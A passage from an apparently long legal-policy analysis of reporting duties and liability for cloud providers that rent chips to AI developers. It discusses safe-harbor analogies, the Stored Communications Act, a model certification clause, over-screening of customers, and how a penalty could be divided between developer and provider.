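Companies that host users' files don't need a certificate from each user to be protected under US copyright law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)*, a host must quickly remove or disable access to material once it receives a proper notice from the copyright owner or has actual or "red flag" knowledge of the infringement. It must also register an agent to receive notices, and it loses protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.

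Another condition is that the host reasonably implement a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. ICLE, a law and economics think tank, complains that courts have interpreted this requirement loosely. A training law could avoid the problem by being specific. For example, a provider that catches a customer making one materially false certification could lose the right to rely on any later certification from that customer or its affiliates.

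The copyright law also generally protects a host from liability to the user whose material it removes in good faith. If the host acted on a copyright owner's notice, it must tell the user and normally restore the material within 14 business days of receiving the user's objection, unless the owner sues. Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice or an objection can owe damages. A cloud customer could similarly have the right to see and correct a report about itself, at least when an investigation doesn't require secrecy.

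Copyright law's system of notices is harder to copy. Studios and record companies search for their own works and tell hosts where they find them, but no private party has the same reason to search for unreported training runs. A government agency could send notices about developers it suspected, but it would then already know much of what the report was supposed to reveal.

Hosts accept the safe harbor's conditions to gain protection from liability. They may need that protection less after *Cox*, which made intent a requirement for contributory infringement, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains. Sony objected that this requirement would leave the safe harbor with no purpose. The Court answered that the safe harbor "merely creates new defenses from liability", as Morrison Foerster's *Supreme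 Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* reports. Justice Sotomayor worried that such narrow liability could undercut the incentives in the copyright law, as Knobbe Martens explains.

The same problem could arise with training reports. If the government could penalize a provider only for what its staff actually knew, the provider would be safe without certifications and would have little reason to collect and check them. A provider would have much more to gain from a reliance rule if it otherwise faced negligence or strict liability.

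### Protection from the customer's lawsuit

A provider that reports a customer may break a confidentiality clause in their contract. If the report is wrong and the customer loses an investor over it, the provider could face a claim for far more than it earned from the rental. The customer might sue even if the report is correct.

Banks faced this risk when they reported customers under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. In 1992 Congress gave them immunity. A bank that reports a possible violation of law to the government isn't liable to any person under federal law, state law or a contract for the disclosure or for not telling the customer about it. The immunity covers both voluntary and mandatory reports, but the government can still bring a case against the bank.

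Courts disagree about whether the bank must have acted in good faith. In 1997 a federal appeals court in Atlanta held that a bank needed a good-faith suspicion of a violation. Two years later, an appeals court in New York found no such requirement in the statute. Under the New York reading, a bank can get a weak lawsuit dismissed early, without a dispute over what its employees believed, but a customer harmed by a malicious report may have no remedy. For training reports, a good-faith requirement seems reasonable when a provider volunteers a suspicion, but it is less necessary when the law requires the provider to report a fact from its own invoices.

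The emergency-powers law behind the January 2024 proposal already provides some immunity. Under it, courts cannot hold anyone liable for acting in good faith and in reliance on the statute or regulations issued under it. If a customer had sued a provider over a required training report, the provider could have used this as a defense, though the customer might have replied that the regulation was unlawful.

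### The Stored Communications Act

The customer's best argument would probably have rested on the Stored Communications Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022) explains that this 1986 law limits what online service providers may disclose about their customers, with exceptions such as disclosures that the government compels. According to a summary by Morrison Foerster (2024), Richard Salgado and Robert Litt argued in a Lawfare article that the 2024 proposal appeared to conflict with the act by requiring providers to disclose customer records without legal process. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce linked to the article in its comments on the proposal.

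The Act applies to companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public over a network, which describes most cloud providers. A company that built a data center for a single tenant might argue that it doesn't serve the public. A provider covered by the Act may not knowingly give a government agency "a record or other information" about a customer, even if it reveals nothing about the customer's files. A customer's name, invoices and chip-hours all seem to count.

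The main exceptions wouldn't let Commerce automatically collect reports about every foreign developer that trained a large model. The government can subpoena a customer's name, address, payment details, connection times and IP addresses. For other records it generally needs a warrant or a court order, and the order requires specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. A provider may also disclose records in an emergency that risks death or serious injury, or when necessary to protect its own rights or property.

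Consent is more promising, because a provider may disclose records if the customer agrees. The provider could require that consent in its contract or in the certification itself. A customer might later argue that its consent wasn't voluntary because the government had made the provider demand it. That argument seems weaker for a company that negotiated an $86.4 million rental with its lawyers present than for someone who clicked "accept" to open a small account.

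Commerce could also have argued that providers needed no other permission, because the emergency-powers law lets the president require reports about the transactions it covers. But the Stored Communications Act is later and more specific about customer records, and its list of exceptions doesn't mention emergency-powers reports. A court could have ruled for either side. If the provider lost, it would owe the customer at least $1,000, and possibly the customer's actual losses, unless it could show that it had relied in good faith on statutory authorization.

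The Act would not stop a developer from reporting its own run. It also does not bar a provider from sharing records with someone outside government, as long as they don't include the contents of communications. Two cloud providers could therefore compare their records of a customer's rentals without violating the Act, though their contracts or antitrust law might still prevent it.

Congress can remove the conflict with one sentence. The Stored Communications Act already has an exception for online services' reports of child sexual abuse material, and a training law should add one for reports of training runs.

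### A model clause

The following clause assumes that Congress has required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and has made cloud providers liable for negligently failing to report such a run on their machines. The clause applies to rentals that could perform at least 2.5 × 10^25 operations at top speed, a quarter of the reporting threshold. If the machines ran at 40 percent of top speed, a developer would have to split a run of 10^26 operations among more than ten providers to avoid signing a certification.

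A provider should be able to rely on its customer's word, and owe no penalty for a missing report, if it follows these rules. Before the rental begins, a senior officer of the developer certifies to the provider and to Commerce who owns the developer, what the chips are for, how many operations the whole model will take, including any performed elsewhere, and whether the developer has filed a report. The developer signs again every three months, and whenever its ownership, its plans or the size of its order changes materially. The provider confirms the developer's identity and ownership, and each month compares the certification with its invoices and the usage readings it already collects. If it learns of facts that would make a careful provider doubt the certification, it asks the developer to explain in writing, and it tells Commerce if it has no convincing answer within ten days. It also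 tells Commerce if a certification shows that a report is due and the developer gives no proof of filing within 15 days. It keeps the certifications, invoices and readings for five years after the rental ends. A developer that lied should owe the provider's penalty as well as its own, and an officer who knowingly signed a false certification should be guilty of a crime. The provider should not be liable to the customer under any law or contract for giving Commerce information that these rules require, or for reporting a suspected false certification in good faith. The Stored Communications Act should not prohibit these disclosures, but this immunity should not permit a provider to disclose the customer's code or training data.

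Suppose that in the hypothetical case the developer, which has few assets, will perform about 6.2 × 10^25 operations on the 20,000 rented chips and another 4 × 10^25 on its own computers, or just over 10^26 in total.

If the developer certifies this honestly, everyone can see that a report is due. The provider waits 15 days for proof of filing. If the developer has forgotten, the reminder will probably be enough. If it still doesn't file, the provider tells Commerce and owes no penalty. The developer might sue for breach of confidentiality, but clause 7 defeats the claim. The provider doesn't need to classify the workload or estimate the total, because the developer has already supplied the number.

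Now suppose the developer certifies a total of 6.2 × 10^25 operations and conceals the work done on its own computers. The provider's invoices cover enough computing time for up to 1.5 × 10^26 operations, so the provider checks its usage readings. They show that its computers ran at about 40 percent of top speed, which matches the false certification because the developer lied only about the work the provider can't see. The provider has no reason to doubt the certification and keeps its protection. If the government later discovers the rest of the training, it can seek both penalties from the developer but will collect little, so the main deterrent is the threat of prosecuting the officer who signed.

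The result changes if one of the developer's engineers emails the provider's support desk in the eighth week to ask for a faster connection to "our own training cluster". The provider now has a specific fact that contradicts the certification. If it asks for an explanation and reports an unconvincing answer, it is still protected. If the support desk sets up the connection and nobody compares the request with the certification, the provider can no longer rely on the developer's word.

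## Would liability make providers turn away or over-report honest customers?

Liability would probably make cloud providers turn away some honest customers and over-report others. If a provider can avoid a penalty only by turning customers away, it has a reason to refuse honest developers that look like dishonest ones. This is a form of over-screening, which also includes delaying or burdening lawful customers to avoid liability. If filing a report takes little effort and removes the risk, the provider will keep its customers and report almost all of them. This is defensive reporting, in which providers file reports of little value because the law punishes a missed report but not a needless one.

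### The margin and the penalty

A cloud provider earns only its margin on a rental, but it may owe the whole penalty if the customer hides a training run. Suppose the margin is $200,000 and each hidden run costs the provider $10 million on average, after allowing for runs that the government never finds. The provider breaks even on a customer whose chance of hiding a run is

$200,000 ÷ $10,000,000 = 2 percent.

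A provider loses money on any customer whose expected penalty exceeds what the customer brings in. Suppose 100 similar developers apply for chips and 3 of them would hide a run, but the provider can't tell which. Each applicant would bring in $200,000 but add $300,000 in expected penalties. The provider refuses them all, so 97 honest developers lose access.

The provider has no reason to consider what those 97 customers lose. If each would have gained $500,000 from the rental after paying for it, the refusals cost them $48.5 million, or about $16 million for each hidden run prevented. Nobody knows whether a hidden run does that much harm. The refusals may not prevent the three hidden runs, because another provider might accept those developers.

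A provider could raise its price instead. Hamdani (2003) warns in *Gatekeeper Liability* that higher prices may drive out only the law-abiding clients. In the example, the provider would have to charge each developer at least $100,000 more to break even. A developer that saves $15 million by hiding a run will pay that. But if 40 honest developers leave, the 3 dishonest ones make up 5 percent of the remaining 60. The expected penalty per customer is then $500,000, so the surcharge has to rise to $300,000, and more honest developers leave.

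As Hamdani points out, liability also gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor their clients. This monitoring can help honest clients. Suppose a $5,000 review sorts the 100 applicants into 90 who each have a 1 percent chance of hiding a run and 10 who each have a 21 percent chance. The provider would accept the 90 and refuse the 10, although about 8 of those 10 are honest. Honest developers are much worse off when the provider has no cheap way to tell customers apart.

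Liability can give providers more reason to turn away small customers than large ones. If a provider's margin is 20 percent, the $86.4 million rental in the hypothetical case earns it $17.3 million and exposes it to a maximum penalty of $172.8 million under the January 2024 proposal. The provider breaks even if it has a 10 percent chance of paying the maximum. A customer that spends $5,000 earns it $1,000 but exposes it to a maximum penalty of $250,000, the lowest maximum under the proposal, so it breaks even at a 0.4 percent chance. Nobody can train a very large model for $5,000, but the proposal also penalized providers for failing to run identity checks, which covered foreign customers of every size.

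### When the provider can file a report instead

Suppose a report costs $500 to file and ends the provider's liability for that customer. The provider gains by filing whenever the chance of a hidden run is above

$500 ÷ $10,000,000 = 0.005 percent,

or 1 in 20,000. It accepts all 100 applicants and reports every one. No honest developer loses access, but 97 of the 100 reports are about honest developers.

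A safe harbor for providers that rely on customers' answers in good faith would also stop the refusals. If $20,000 of checks protects a provider that has no reason to doubt those answers, the provider earns $180,000 on any applicant that passes, even one that is lying. It would skip the checks only for customers with less than a 0.2 percent chance of hiding a run, because the provider's expected penalty for serving them unchecked is below $20,000.

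The safe harbor reduces needless reports only if lawmakers write the reporting rule to match. A provider that can end its liability with any $500 report won't spend $20,000 on checks, so it will go on reporting everyone. Lawmakers could instead let a report protect the provider only after it has made the checks. Filing then gains it nothing unless the checks turn up a red flag. Suppose they do so for one of the three dishonest applicants and two of the honest ones:

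| Rule | Honest developers refused | Reports filed | Dishonest developers reported | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability that a report doesn't remove | 97 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Any $500 report ends liability | 0 | 100 | 3 | $19.95 million |
| Any $500 report or $20,000 of checks ends liability | 0 | 100 | 3 | $19.95 million |
| Checks end liability; a report protects only after checks | 0 | 3 | 1 | About $18 million |

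The last rule nearly eliminates needless reports, but the government doesn't hear about two of the dishonest developers. If there are only 100 applicants, it's probably better for the provider to report everyone, since a few officials could read all the reports in a week or two. If there are 100,000, nobody will read most of the reports.

### Crying wolf

US banks must report transactions they suspect involve crime. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) gave the first formal model of how such a duty can backfire. In the model, banks monitor transactions and report suspicious ones, and the government uses the reports to decide whom to investigate. A bank that fails to report money laundering pays a fine. If the fine is too high, banks also report transactions they find less suspicious, and the reports become less informative.

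More reports can lead to fewer arrests. Suppose investigators have time for 20 cases. If banks report only their 20 most suspicious customers, and half are criminals, the investigators catch 10. If banks report 1,000 customers, 25 of whom are criminals, and don't reveal which ones they suspect, investigators who choose 20 at random will catch fewer than one on average.

Takáts suggested lower fines and a fee for each report. In the cloud example, the fee would have to be large, because it and the filing cost would have to total $100,000 to stop the provider from reporting customers with less than a 1 percent chance of hiding a run. A provider with a $200,000 margin would still accept a customer above that threshold, pay the fee and file. But a provider with a $50,000 margin would turn that customer away, so the fee would replace defensive reporting with over-screening.

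Reports about large rentals would also be easier to rank than reports about suspicious payments. Officials could sort them by chip-hours, which the provider knows from its invoices, without having to guess how suspicious the provider's staff were. Over-reporting would therefore do less damage than in Takáts's model, at least if the duty to report depended on the size of the rental.

American banks file a lot of suspicious activity reports. In 1997 they filed about 81,000. In fiscal year 2023 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network received about 4.6 million, although that figure also includes reports from casinos, money transmitters and other businesses. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, surveyed 19 of them in 2018 and found that they had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 reports in a year. At the banks that kept track, a median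 of 4 percent of the reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement.

That 4 percent probably understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can search the Treasury's database without contacting the bank. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed staff at six law enforcement agencies for a 2020 report. It estimated that 72 percent had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Both figures can be right, since the database may help most investigators even if most reports in it are useless.

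Banks must also report all cash transactions above $10,000, without having to judge the customer's motives. In 2024 the GAO found that law enforcement had looked at only about 5 percent of the reports filed over ten years. In 2023 the threshold was still the same as in the 1970s, so inflation had brought in many ordinary transactions. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold for training runs could likewise bring in many ordinary runs.

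Stricter enforcement doesn't always produce just more low-quality reports. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) used detailed data from the Bank of Italy and Italy's anti-money-laundering authority to compare changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks over the same period. Inspected banks filed more reports afterward, especially if the authorities took some action, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. Unlike a larger fine, which only gives a bank more to fear, an inspector can explain what the bank has been missing. In the Netherlands, where banks and officials cooperated more informally, banks filed fewer reports in the 2000s while the quality improved.

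### Closed bank accounts

American banks generally don't have to close a customer's account after reporting it, but many do. In a 2018 report on banks near the Mexican border, the GAO estimated that about 80 percent had closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 because of money-laundering risk. About the same share had limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk, because those customers drew closer attention from regulators. These estimates come from a survey and have a margin of error of 11 percentage points. They count banks rather than accounts, so they don't show how many honest customers lost service, and some of the closed accounts presumably belonged to criminals.

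A 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, an advocacy group, covered 305 American charities that work abroad. About two-thirds reported trouble with banks. Roughly 37 percent reported delayed transfers, but only about 6 percent reported closed accounts. If cloud providers behaved the same way, they would make many more honest developers wait for chips than they would turn away.

The government has since tried to reduce account closures and needless reports. In August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to stop encouraging banks to consider reputational risk, and to look for banks that had refused customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business. That October the Treasury and bank regulators told banks that they didn't have to document each decision not to report a customer, and that a transaction close to the $10,000 cash threshold was not in itself a reason to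 file a suspicious activity report.

In December 2025 a bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, published preliminary findings that the nine largest banks it supervises had restricted services to some lawful industries between 2020 and 2023. Many of these restrictions, such as those on oil companies and gun makers, seem to have been motivated more by the banks' concern for their reputations than by anti-money-laundering penalties, so they are poor evidence of what liability does. The October guidance is more relevant, because regulators wouldn't have needed to tell banks which paperwork to skip if banks had been filing only what the law required.

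### Wrongful copyright takedowns

Companies that host users' files face a similar choice. A host that ignores a valid copyright notice may lose its safe harbor from liability, but if it removes lawful material, it usually risks only annoying the user.

In 2004 the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom tested ten Dutch hosts. It posted an 1871 text by Multatuli that was long out of copyright, then complained about it from a free email account in the name of an invented society. Seven of the ten hosts removed the text. The sample is small and old, but the researchers knew the complaint was false.

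In larger studies, researchers have to judge whether real complaints are valid. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, examined a random sample of 1,826 removal requests from a set of more than 108 million, nearly all of them sent to Google's web search. About 4 percent of the requests targeted material that clearly wasn't the work in question, and nearly 30 percent raised some doubt about their validity. The study measured errors in the requests but not how often Google wrongly complied.

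Requiring a sworn statement may discourage false complaints. *How 'Liberty' Disappeared from Cyberspace* (Ahlert, Marsden and Yung, 2004) describes a test in which the researchers sent copyright complaints to one British and one American host about a chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, which is out of copyright. The British host removed the chapter almost immediately. The American host asked for a statement under penalty of perjury, and the researchers gave up.

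A file host loses almost nothing by removing one user's page, but a cloud provider that refuses the hypothetical rental gives up $17.3 million. The copyright studies are therefore a better guide to how providers would treat small accounts than to how they would treat their largest customers.

### Developers most likely to lose access

A provider can't tell whether a developer is honest, so it will probably judge by what it can see, such as the developer's nationality and years in business. A foreign university laboratory that rents $50,000 of computing earns the provider $10,000 in profit at a 20 percent margin. If the provider has to spend $20,000 on checks before it can rely on the laboratory's word, it would lose money by accepting the rental. A reliance rule won't protect this customer unless the law exempts small rentals.

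A start-up may spend enough to justify the checks, but it has no history with the provider and, unlike a large laboratory, may be unable to reimburse the provider for a penalty.

Customers of resellers can lose access because the provider earns less from them. Suppose the provider makes $200,000 on a developer that rents directly but only $50,000 if the same developer comes through a reseller. The chance of a hidden run at which the provider breaks even then drops from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. Because the reseller holds the account, the provider may also drop the reseller and cut off all its customers.

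A court considered this kind of harm in a housing case discussed on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. The court declined to make landlords responsible for keeping out tenants who might be gang members. It worried that landlords would refuse anyone with an arrest or conviction for a crime that could have involved a gang, and that many Californians would unfairly lose housing. A company turned away by one cloud provider usually has more alternatives than a family looking for an apartment, but very large clusters are scarce.

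The 2024 proposal for cloud providers drew similar warnings. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition predicted that vague standards and large penalties would push providers toward overly burdensome checks. It argued that providers might have to deny access to people whose identity they couldn't verify. It was especially concerned about people under repressive governments, who rely on private internet services and may have good reasons not to give their names. Others might lie about their identity or go to foreign providers.

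The coalition also predicted that providers would have to report every foreign customer's AI model. Such defensive reporting is plausible, but mainly because no threshold is stated. If the law set the threshold at 10^26 operations, a provider would have no reason to report a customer with eight chips, because it can tell that the customer will not reach that number.

The President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC) had predicted other side effects in 2023. According to the coalition's quotations from the committee's report, requirements to verify foreign customers could increase friction with American allies, whose help the United States needs against cyber threats. They could also do "more harm than good" by expanding the market for stolen identities, because attackers would pay for accounts that looked legitimate. The committee noted that nobody had briefed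 it on any rigorous studies of the tradeoffs, so its predictions were expert judgment about hackers and identity checks. They don't measure how many developers would lose access under a training-report rule. The coalition also had an interest in repeating them, because it represents companies that would have had to pay for the checks.

### The first weeks of the November 2026 rule

The export rule on remote access to chips gives some early evidence of how suppliers react. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, November 26, 2026) relayed a CNBC report based on two unnamed sources. According to that report, companies that sell Nvidia chips had told neoclouds, firms that rent out AI computing power, that they wouldn't supply chips if *any* of the capacity went to Chinese companies. The rule requires a license only above the equivalent of roughly 760 high-end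 chips. If the report is right, a neocloud could lose its supply for renting eight chips to a Chinese retailer, which would be clear over-screening.

Refusing to sell to neoclouds that rent to Chinese companies is attractive because it saves sellers work. Sellers don't rent to the Chinese companies themselves, so it's hard for them to check whether a neocloud stays below the threshold, which is itself ambiguous. Morrison Foerster also advises operators with several sites to assess whether to separate the computing power they sell to these customers from the rest.

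The rule may not be the only reason for the refusals. Nvidia had already told data-center partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to a Financial Times report that Stan (2026) relayed on November 3 in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*. Congress was also pushing for tighter controls. Some suppliers might have cut off Chinese customers anyway, though a complete ban so soon after the rule took effect is unlikely to be a coincidence.

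Nvidia also reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations*, 2026). Most shipments of advanced chips to those countries now need a license, so not all of the pause is over-screening. But if it includes the American-owned buyers that the license rule exempts, it goes further than the rule requires.

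Lenders have become cautious too. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026), a summary of news reports, banks halted about $500 million in loans to the company Aolani, and one executive said there was no guidance on how to apply for a license. Nanos, Patel and Sherman write in *No Red Flags* (2026) that data-center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

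Their firm, SemiAnalysis, has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That figure doesn't separate large Chinese rentals, which the rule was meant to restrict, from lawful business that suppliers gave up out of caution. Some honest customers elsewhere may benefit. Stan reports that Asian data centers are looking for American customers and that the rental price of Nvidia's B300 chips has fallen about 7 percent in a month.

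Above the threshold, a supplier subject to the export rule needs a license, which Commerce may refuse. The supplier can't just file a report and go ahead with the deal. The rule is therefore a better guide to how providers would act if they could protect themselves only by turning customers away than to how they would act under a duty to report training runs.

### Exempting small customers

A law could spare almost all cloud customers by applying only to very large rentals. The model clause in the previous section, for example, applies only to rentals of about $14 million or more. The checks would cost $20,000, which adds about 0.14 percent to a $14 million bill. A university laboratory with a $50,000 budget wouldn't need checks.

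The exemption works only if the provider can apply it using its own invoices. If the provider has to judge whether a customer's model "could" be dangerous, small customers may still look risky. The exemption would also protect fewer developers over time. If lawmakers lowered the reporting threshold to 10^25 operations and the checks started at a quarter of that, they would apply to rentals costing about $1.4 million. An extra $20,000 on such a bill is still affordable, but many more start-ups would face the checks.

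The wait could cost customers more than the checks. In the bank survey that the coalition cited, a customer review took between 31 and 210 days. A start-up that spends $1 million a month on salaries would spend about $7 million during a 210-day review and lose time to its competitors. A cloud provider may have more reason to hurry than a bank, because it wants the rental to begin. A law could also set a deadline, or let training start while the provider finishes its checks.

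### Customers the provider already knows

Providers usually negotiate large rentals in person, so they should know their largest customers without an expensive investigation. Faisal (2026) reports in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that Nvidia is asking neoclouds for each customer's name and capacity needs. If neoclouds can give this information to a chip supplier, they can probably record it for a regulator without much extra work.

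A name and an order size don't show what the customer plans to train, and a provider knows an established laboratory better than a company that began renting last month. If providers rely on familiarity, start-ups will face most of the delays and refusals. Providers may also not know who a reseller's customers are, because resellers don't want to share their customer lists with a supplier that could take the business.

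### Reporting without refusing

In the worked example, a provider that can file a report for $500 has no reason to turn away a customer and give up a $200,000 margin. But banks' experience suggests that a provider might still do so. A bank that has reported a customer several times may look careless if it keeps the account and the customer turns out to be a criminal. It also has to pay staff to monitor the account.

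If providers had to report every rental above a certain size, a report wouldn't accuse the customer of anything, and it would be no more embarrassing for an honest developer than an employer's report of someone's wages. But if providers had to report only developers they suspected, investors might treat a report as a bad sign, and a provider might drop the developer rather than keep defending its decision to serve them.

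A provider could lose business by filing even a routine report if the developer wants secrecy. Suppose reporting a customer brings a 10 percent chance of losing its $200,000 account. The expected cost of the report is then $500 plus $20,000, and the provider files only when the chance of a hidden run is above about 0.2 percent. The risk of losing the account reduces defensive reporting, but it also gives the provider a reason not to file useful reports. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* describes both problems in corporate law, where gatekeepers may care more about escaping liability than about preventing wrongdoing, and depend on the clients they are supposed to watch.

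If every provider has to report rentals of the same size, a developer can't avoid being reported by switching providers, so a provider is less likely to lose customers by filing. The law should also state that a provider may keep serving a customer it has reported unless the government orders it to stop. Otherwise a provider could reasonably worry that prosecutors would later use its report as proof that it knew about the run and kept renting out the chips.

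## If both are liable, how should the penalty be divided?

If the developer and the cloud provider can both pay, they can shift the penalty between themselves by contract, so the legal division matters less than it seems. It matters much more when the developer can't pay its share, because the government then has to give up some of the money or collect it from the cloud provider.

Lawmakers have four main designs to choose from:

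- Each company has its own reporting duty and its own penalty.
- Both companies are liable for the whole of a single penalty (joint and several liability), so the government can collect it from either.
- The provider pays only what the government can't collect from the developer, because the developer is out of reach or has too little money.
- Both companies report on the same run, and the government investigates if the reports don't match.

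### A $100 million penalty

Suppose the penalty for an unreported run is $100 million and the developer has $20 million. If the law fixes the developer's share at 70 percent and the provider's at 30 percent, the developer owes $70 million but can pay only $20 million. The provider pays its $30 million, and the government collects $50 million in total.

Under joint and several liability, the government collects the full $100 million, $80 million of it from the provider. It could also demand everything from the provider, which would then have to recover the developer's share through what lawyers call a right of contribution. If the shares are still 70 and 30 percent, the provider can claim $70 million from the developer but will get $20 million at most.

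The table compares these results with the other designs when both companies are at fault. The separate penalties are $100 million for the developer and $30 million for the provider. In the matched design, a provider that files nothing owes $1 million.

| Design | Developer has $20 million | Developer has $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares of one penalty | Developer $20 million, provider $30 million | Developer $70 million, provider $30 million |
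| Separate duties and penalties | Developer $20 million, provider $30 million | Developer $100 million, provider $30 million |
| Joint and several, with contribution | Developer $20 million, provider $80 million | Developer $70 million, provider $30 million |
| Provider as backup | Developer $20 million, provider $80 million | Developer $100 million, provider nothing |
| Matched reports | Developer $20 million, provider $1 million | Developer $100 million, provider $1 million |

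American courts have long applied joint and several liability to hazardous waste under the Superfund law of 1980. The government can charge one company for a whole cleanup unless the company shows that the harm can be divided. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 2000) compared this rule with one under which each defendant pays only its own share. It concluded that neither is always better, and that which one deters more depends on the defendants' solvency. *Evaluating the Effects of Alternative Superfund Liability Rules* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1995) had also found that no rule was best overall in a simple case much like this one, where a government tries to recover its costs from two defendants.

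*Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* (Kornhauser, 2013) distinguishes indivisible harm from separate injuries. Joint and several liability helps make each wrongdoer bear the cost of its conduct when the harm is indivisible, while paying only one's own share is enough when the injuries are separate. An unreported run can fit either description, depending on what the law requires. If it requires one report, the failure to file is indivisible. If it requires a report from each company, there are two failures, and each company can pay for its own. Lawmakers therefore partly settle how to divide the penalty when they decide who has to file.

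### What each company would do differently

None of these ways of dividing a penalty changes how much a developer with only $20 million can lose. Such a developer will act differently only if the provider checks on it, turns it away or makes detection more likely.

Dividing a single penalty can weaken a rich developer's incentive to report a run. Suppose the penalty is $100 million, the developer's share is 70 percent and the chance of detection is 30 percent. The developer then expects to lose 0.30 × $70 million = $21 million by hiding a run, compared with $30 million if it owes the whole penalty. A developer that gains $25 million by hiding the run would therefore hide it only if the penalty is divided. Lawmakers who choose joint and several liability can avoid this by letting the provider recover from the developer everything the provider pays, and giving the developer no claim against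 the provider.

The provider's expected loss from the poor developer's hidden run is 0.30 × $30 million = $9 million under fixed shares and 0.30 × $80 million = $24 million under joint and several liability. Suppose a $240,000 investigation would reliably expose such a run in time for the provider to report it. The investigation is worth the money if the chance that this customer is hiding a run is above about 2.7 percent under fixed shares, or above 1 percent under joint and several liability.

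If the provider pays only when the developer can't, it still has as much reason to investigate a poor developer but no reason to investigate a rich one. That seems sensible, because fines deter rich developers better. But a startup may spend its money on the run before the penalty is due, so the provider can't tell from the startup's assets when they sign the contract whether it could pay.

Backup liability also needs a rule for when the government has tried hard enough to collect from the developer. Without one, the provider could insist on years of lawsuits in foreign courts before it pays anything. A law could treat the developer as unable to pay if it still owes the money 180 days after a final penalty order.

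Separate duties fit best with a fault standard, under which a careful provider owes nothing even if the developer owes $100 million. *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1989) analyzes the sharing of damages separately under negligence and strict liability. The distinction matters here too, because if joint and several liability applies only to a negligent provider, the government collects $20 million of the $100 million from the developer and nothing from a careful provider. The government can be sure of collecting the other $80 million only if the provider is strictly liable.

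### Matching two reports

In the matched design, the provider uses its invoices to report who rented how many chips and for how long. The developer reports what it did with those chips, along with any training of the same model elsewhere. Officials should then compare chip-hours rather than operations, because the provider can calculate only an upper bound on operations, and the two figures would rarely agree even if both companies were honest.

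In the hypothetical case, the provider reports 43.2 million chip-hours. If the developer accounts for only 10 million, an official asks about the other 33.2 million. The developer may have used them to serve chatbot users or test smaller models, and can explain that without handing over its code. If the developer files nothing, the mismatch is obvious.

Matching can deter a developer that no larger fine would deter, because it makes detection more likely. If it raised the chance of detection from 30 to 80 percent, the developer with $20 million in the earlier example would expect to lose $16 million by hiding a run, more than the $15 million it would gain. Nobody has tested how much matching would raise that chance for training runs.

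The provider has to be careful with its billing records but has little reason to look further. A dishonest developer can therefore account for every chip-hour but describe the training as something else, so officials would still need to audit some developers whose reports match. Matching also fails if the two companies agree on the same false figures, or if the developer uses its own chips.

### When a contract can move the cost

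Economists have argued since Ronald Coase's work in 1960 that if two companies can bargain freely and cheaply, it shouldn't matter which one the law makes liable. They will arrange for the company that can avoid a loss at lower cost to do so.

Suppose a developer with ample assets has a 1 percent chance of missing a report by mistake, and the penalty is $100 million. The expected penalty is $1 million. The developer can remove the risk by spending $100,000 to count its operations carefully, while the provider would have to spend $400,000 to do the same from outside. If the law penalizes the developer, the developer will spend the $100,000.

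If the law penalizes the provider instead, the provider could spend $400,000 and add it to the rent. Both companies do better if the developer signs an indemnity, a promise to reimburse the provider for the penalty. The developer then has the same reason as before to spend $100,000, and the companies can split the $300,000 they save. The same reasoning applies if the law splits the penalty 70–30 or any other way.

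The argument is about what is cheapest for the two companies, which may include hiding the run together. In the earlier example, hiding the run gains the developer $15 million. If shares are fixed and the developer has $20 million, the two companies can lose at most $50 million. At a 30 percent chance of detection, they expect to lose $15 million and so break even. Under joint and several liability they expect to lose $30 million, so the developer couldn't afford to pay an informed provider enough to keep quiet. The statute does affect the outcome here, because it determines how much the two companies can lose.

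An indemnity is also worth no more than the developer's assets. The provider could ask for an $80 million deposit, but on an $86.4 million rental this would nearly double the cash the developer needs.

A provider can't see how carefully a developer counts operations, so it can't charge careless developers more. An indemnity from the developer deals with this if the developer is honest and can afford the penalty, because the developer then pays for its own mistakes. It doesn't protect the provider from a developer that intends to hide a run and disappear, since that developer will sign any promise. If the provider agrees to bear the penalty, the developer has less reason to be careful.

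Some penalties may also be impossible to pass on, because courts may refuse to enforce a promise to reimburse someone for deliberate wrongdoing, and Congress could prohibit such promises in a reporting law. A ban makes sense for a provider that knew about a run and broke its own duty to report it, because the promise of reimbursement would remove its reason to report. It makes less sense for a careful provider that is liable only for the developer's breach. In that case, the developer should reimburse the provider if possible.

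### Three cloud contracts

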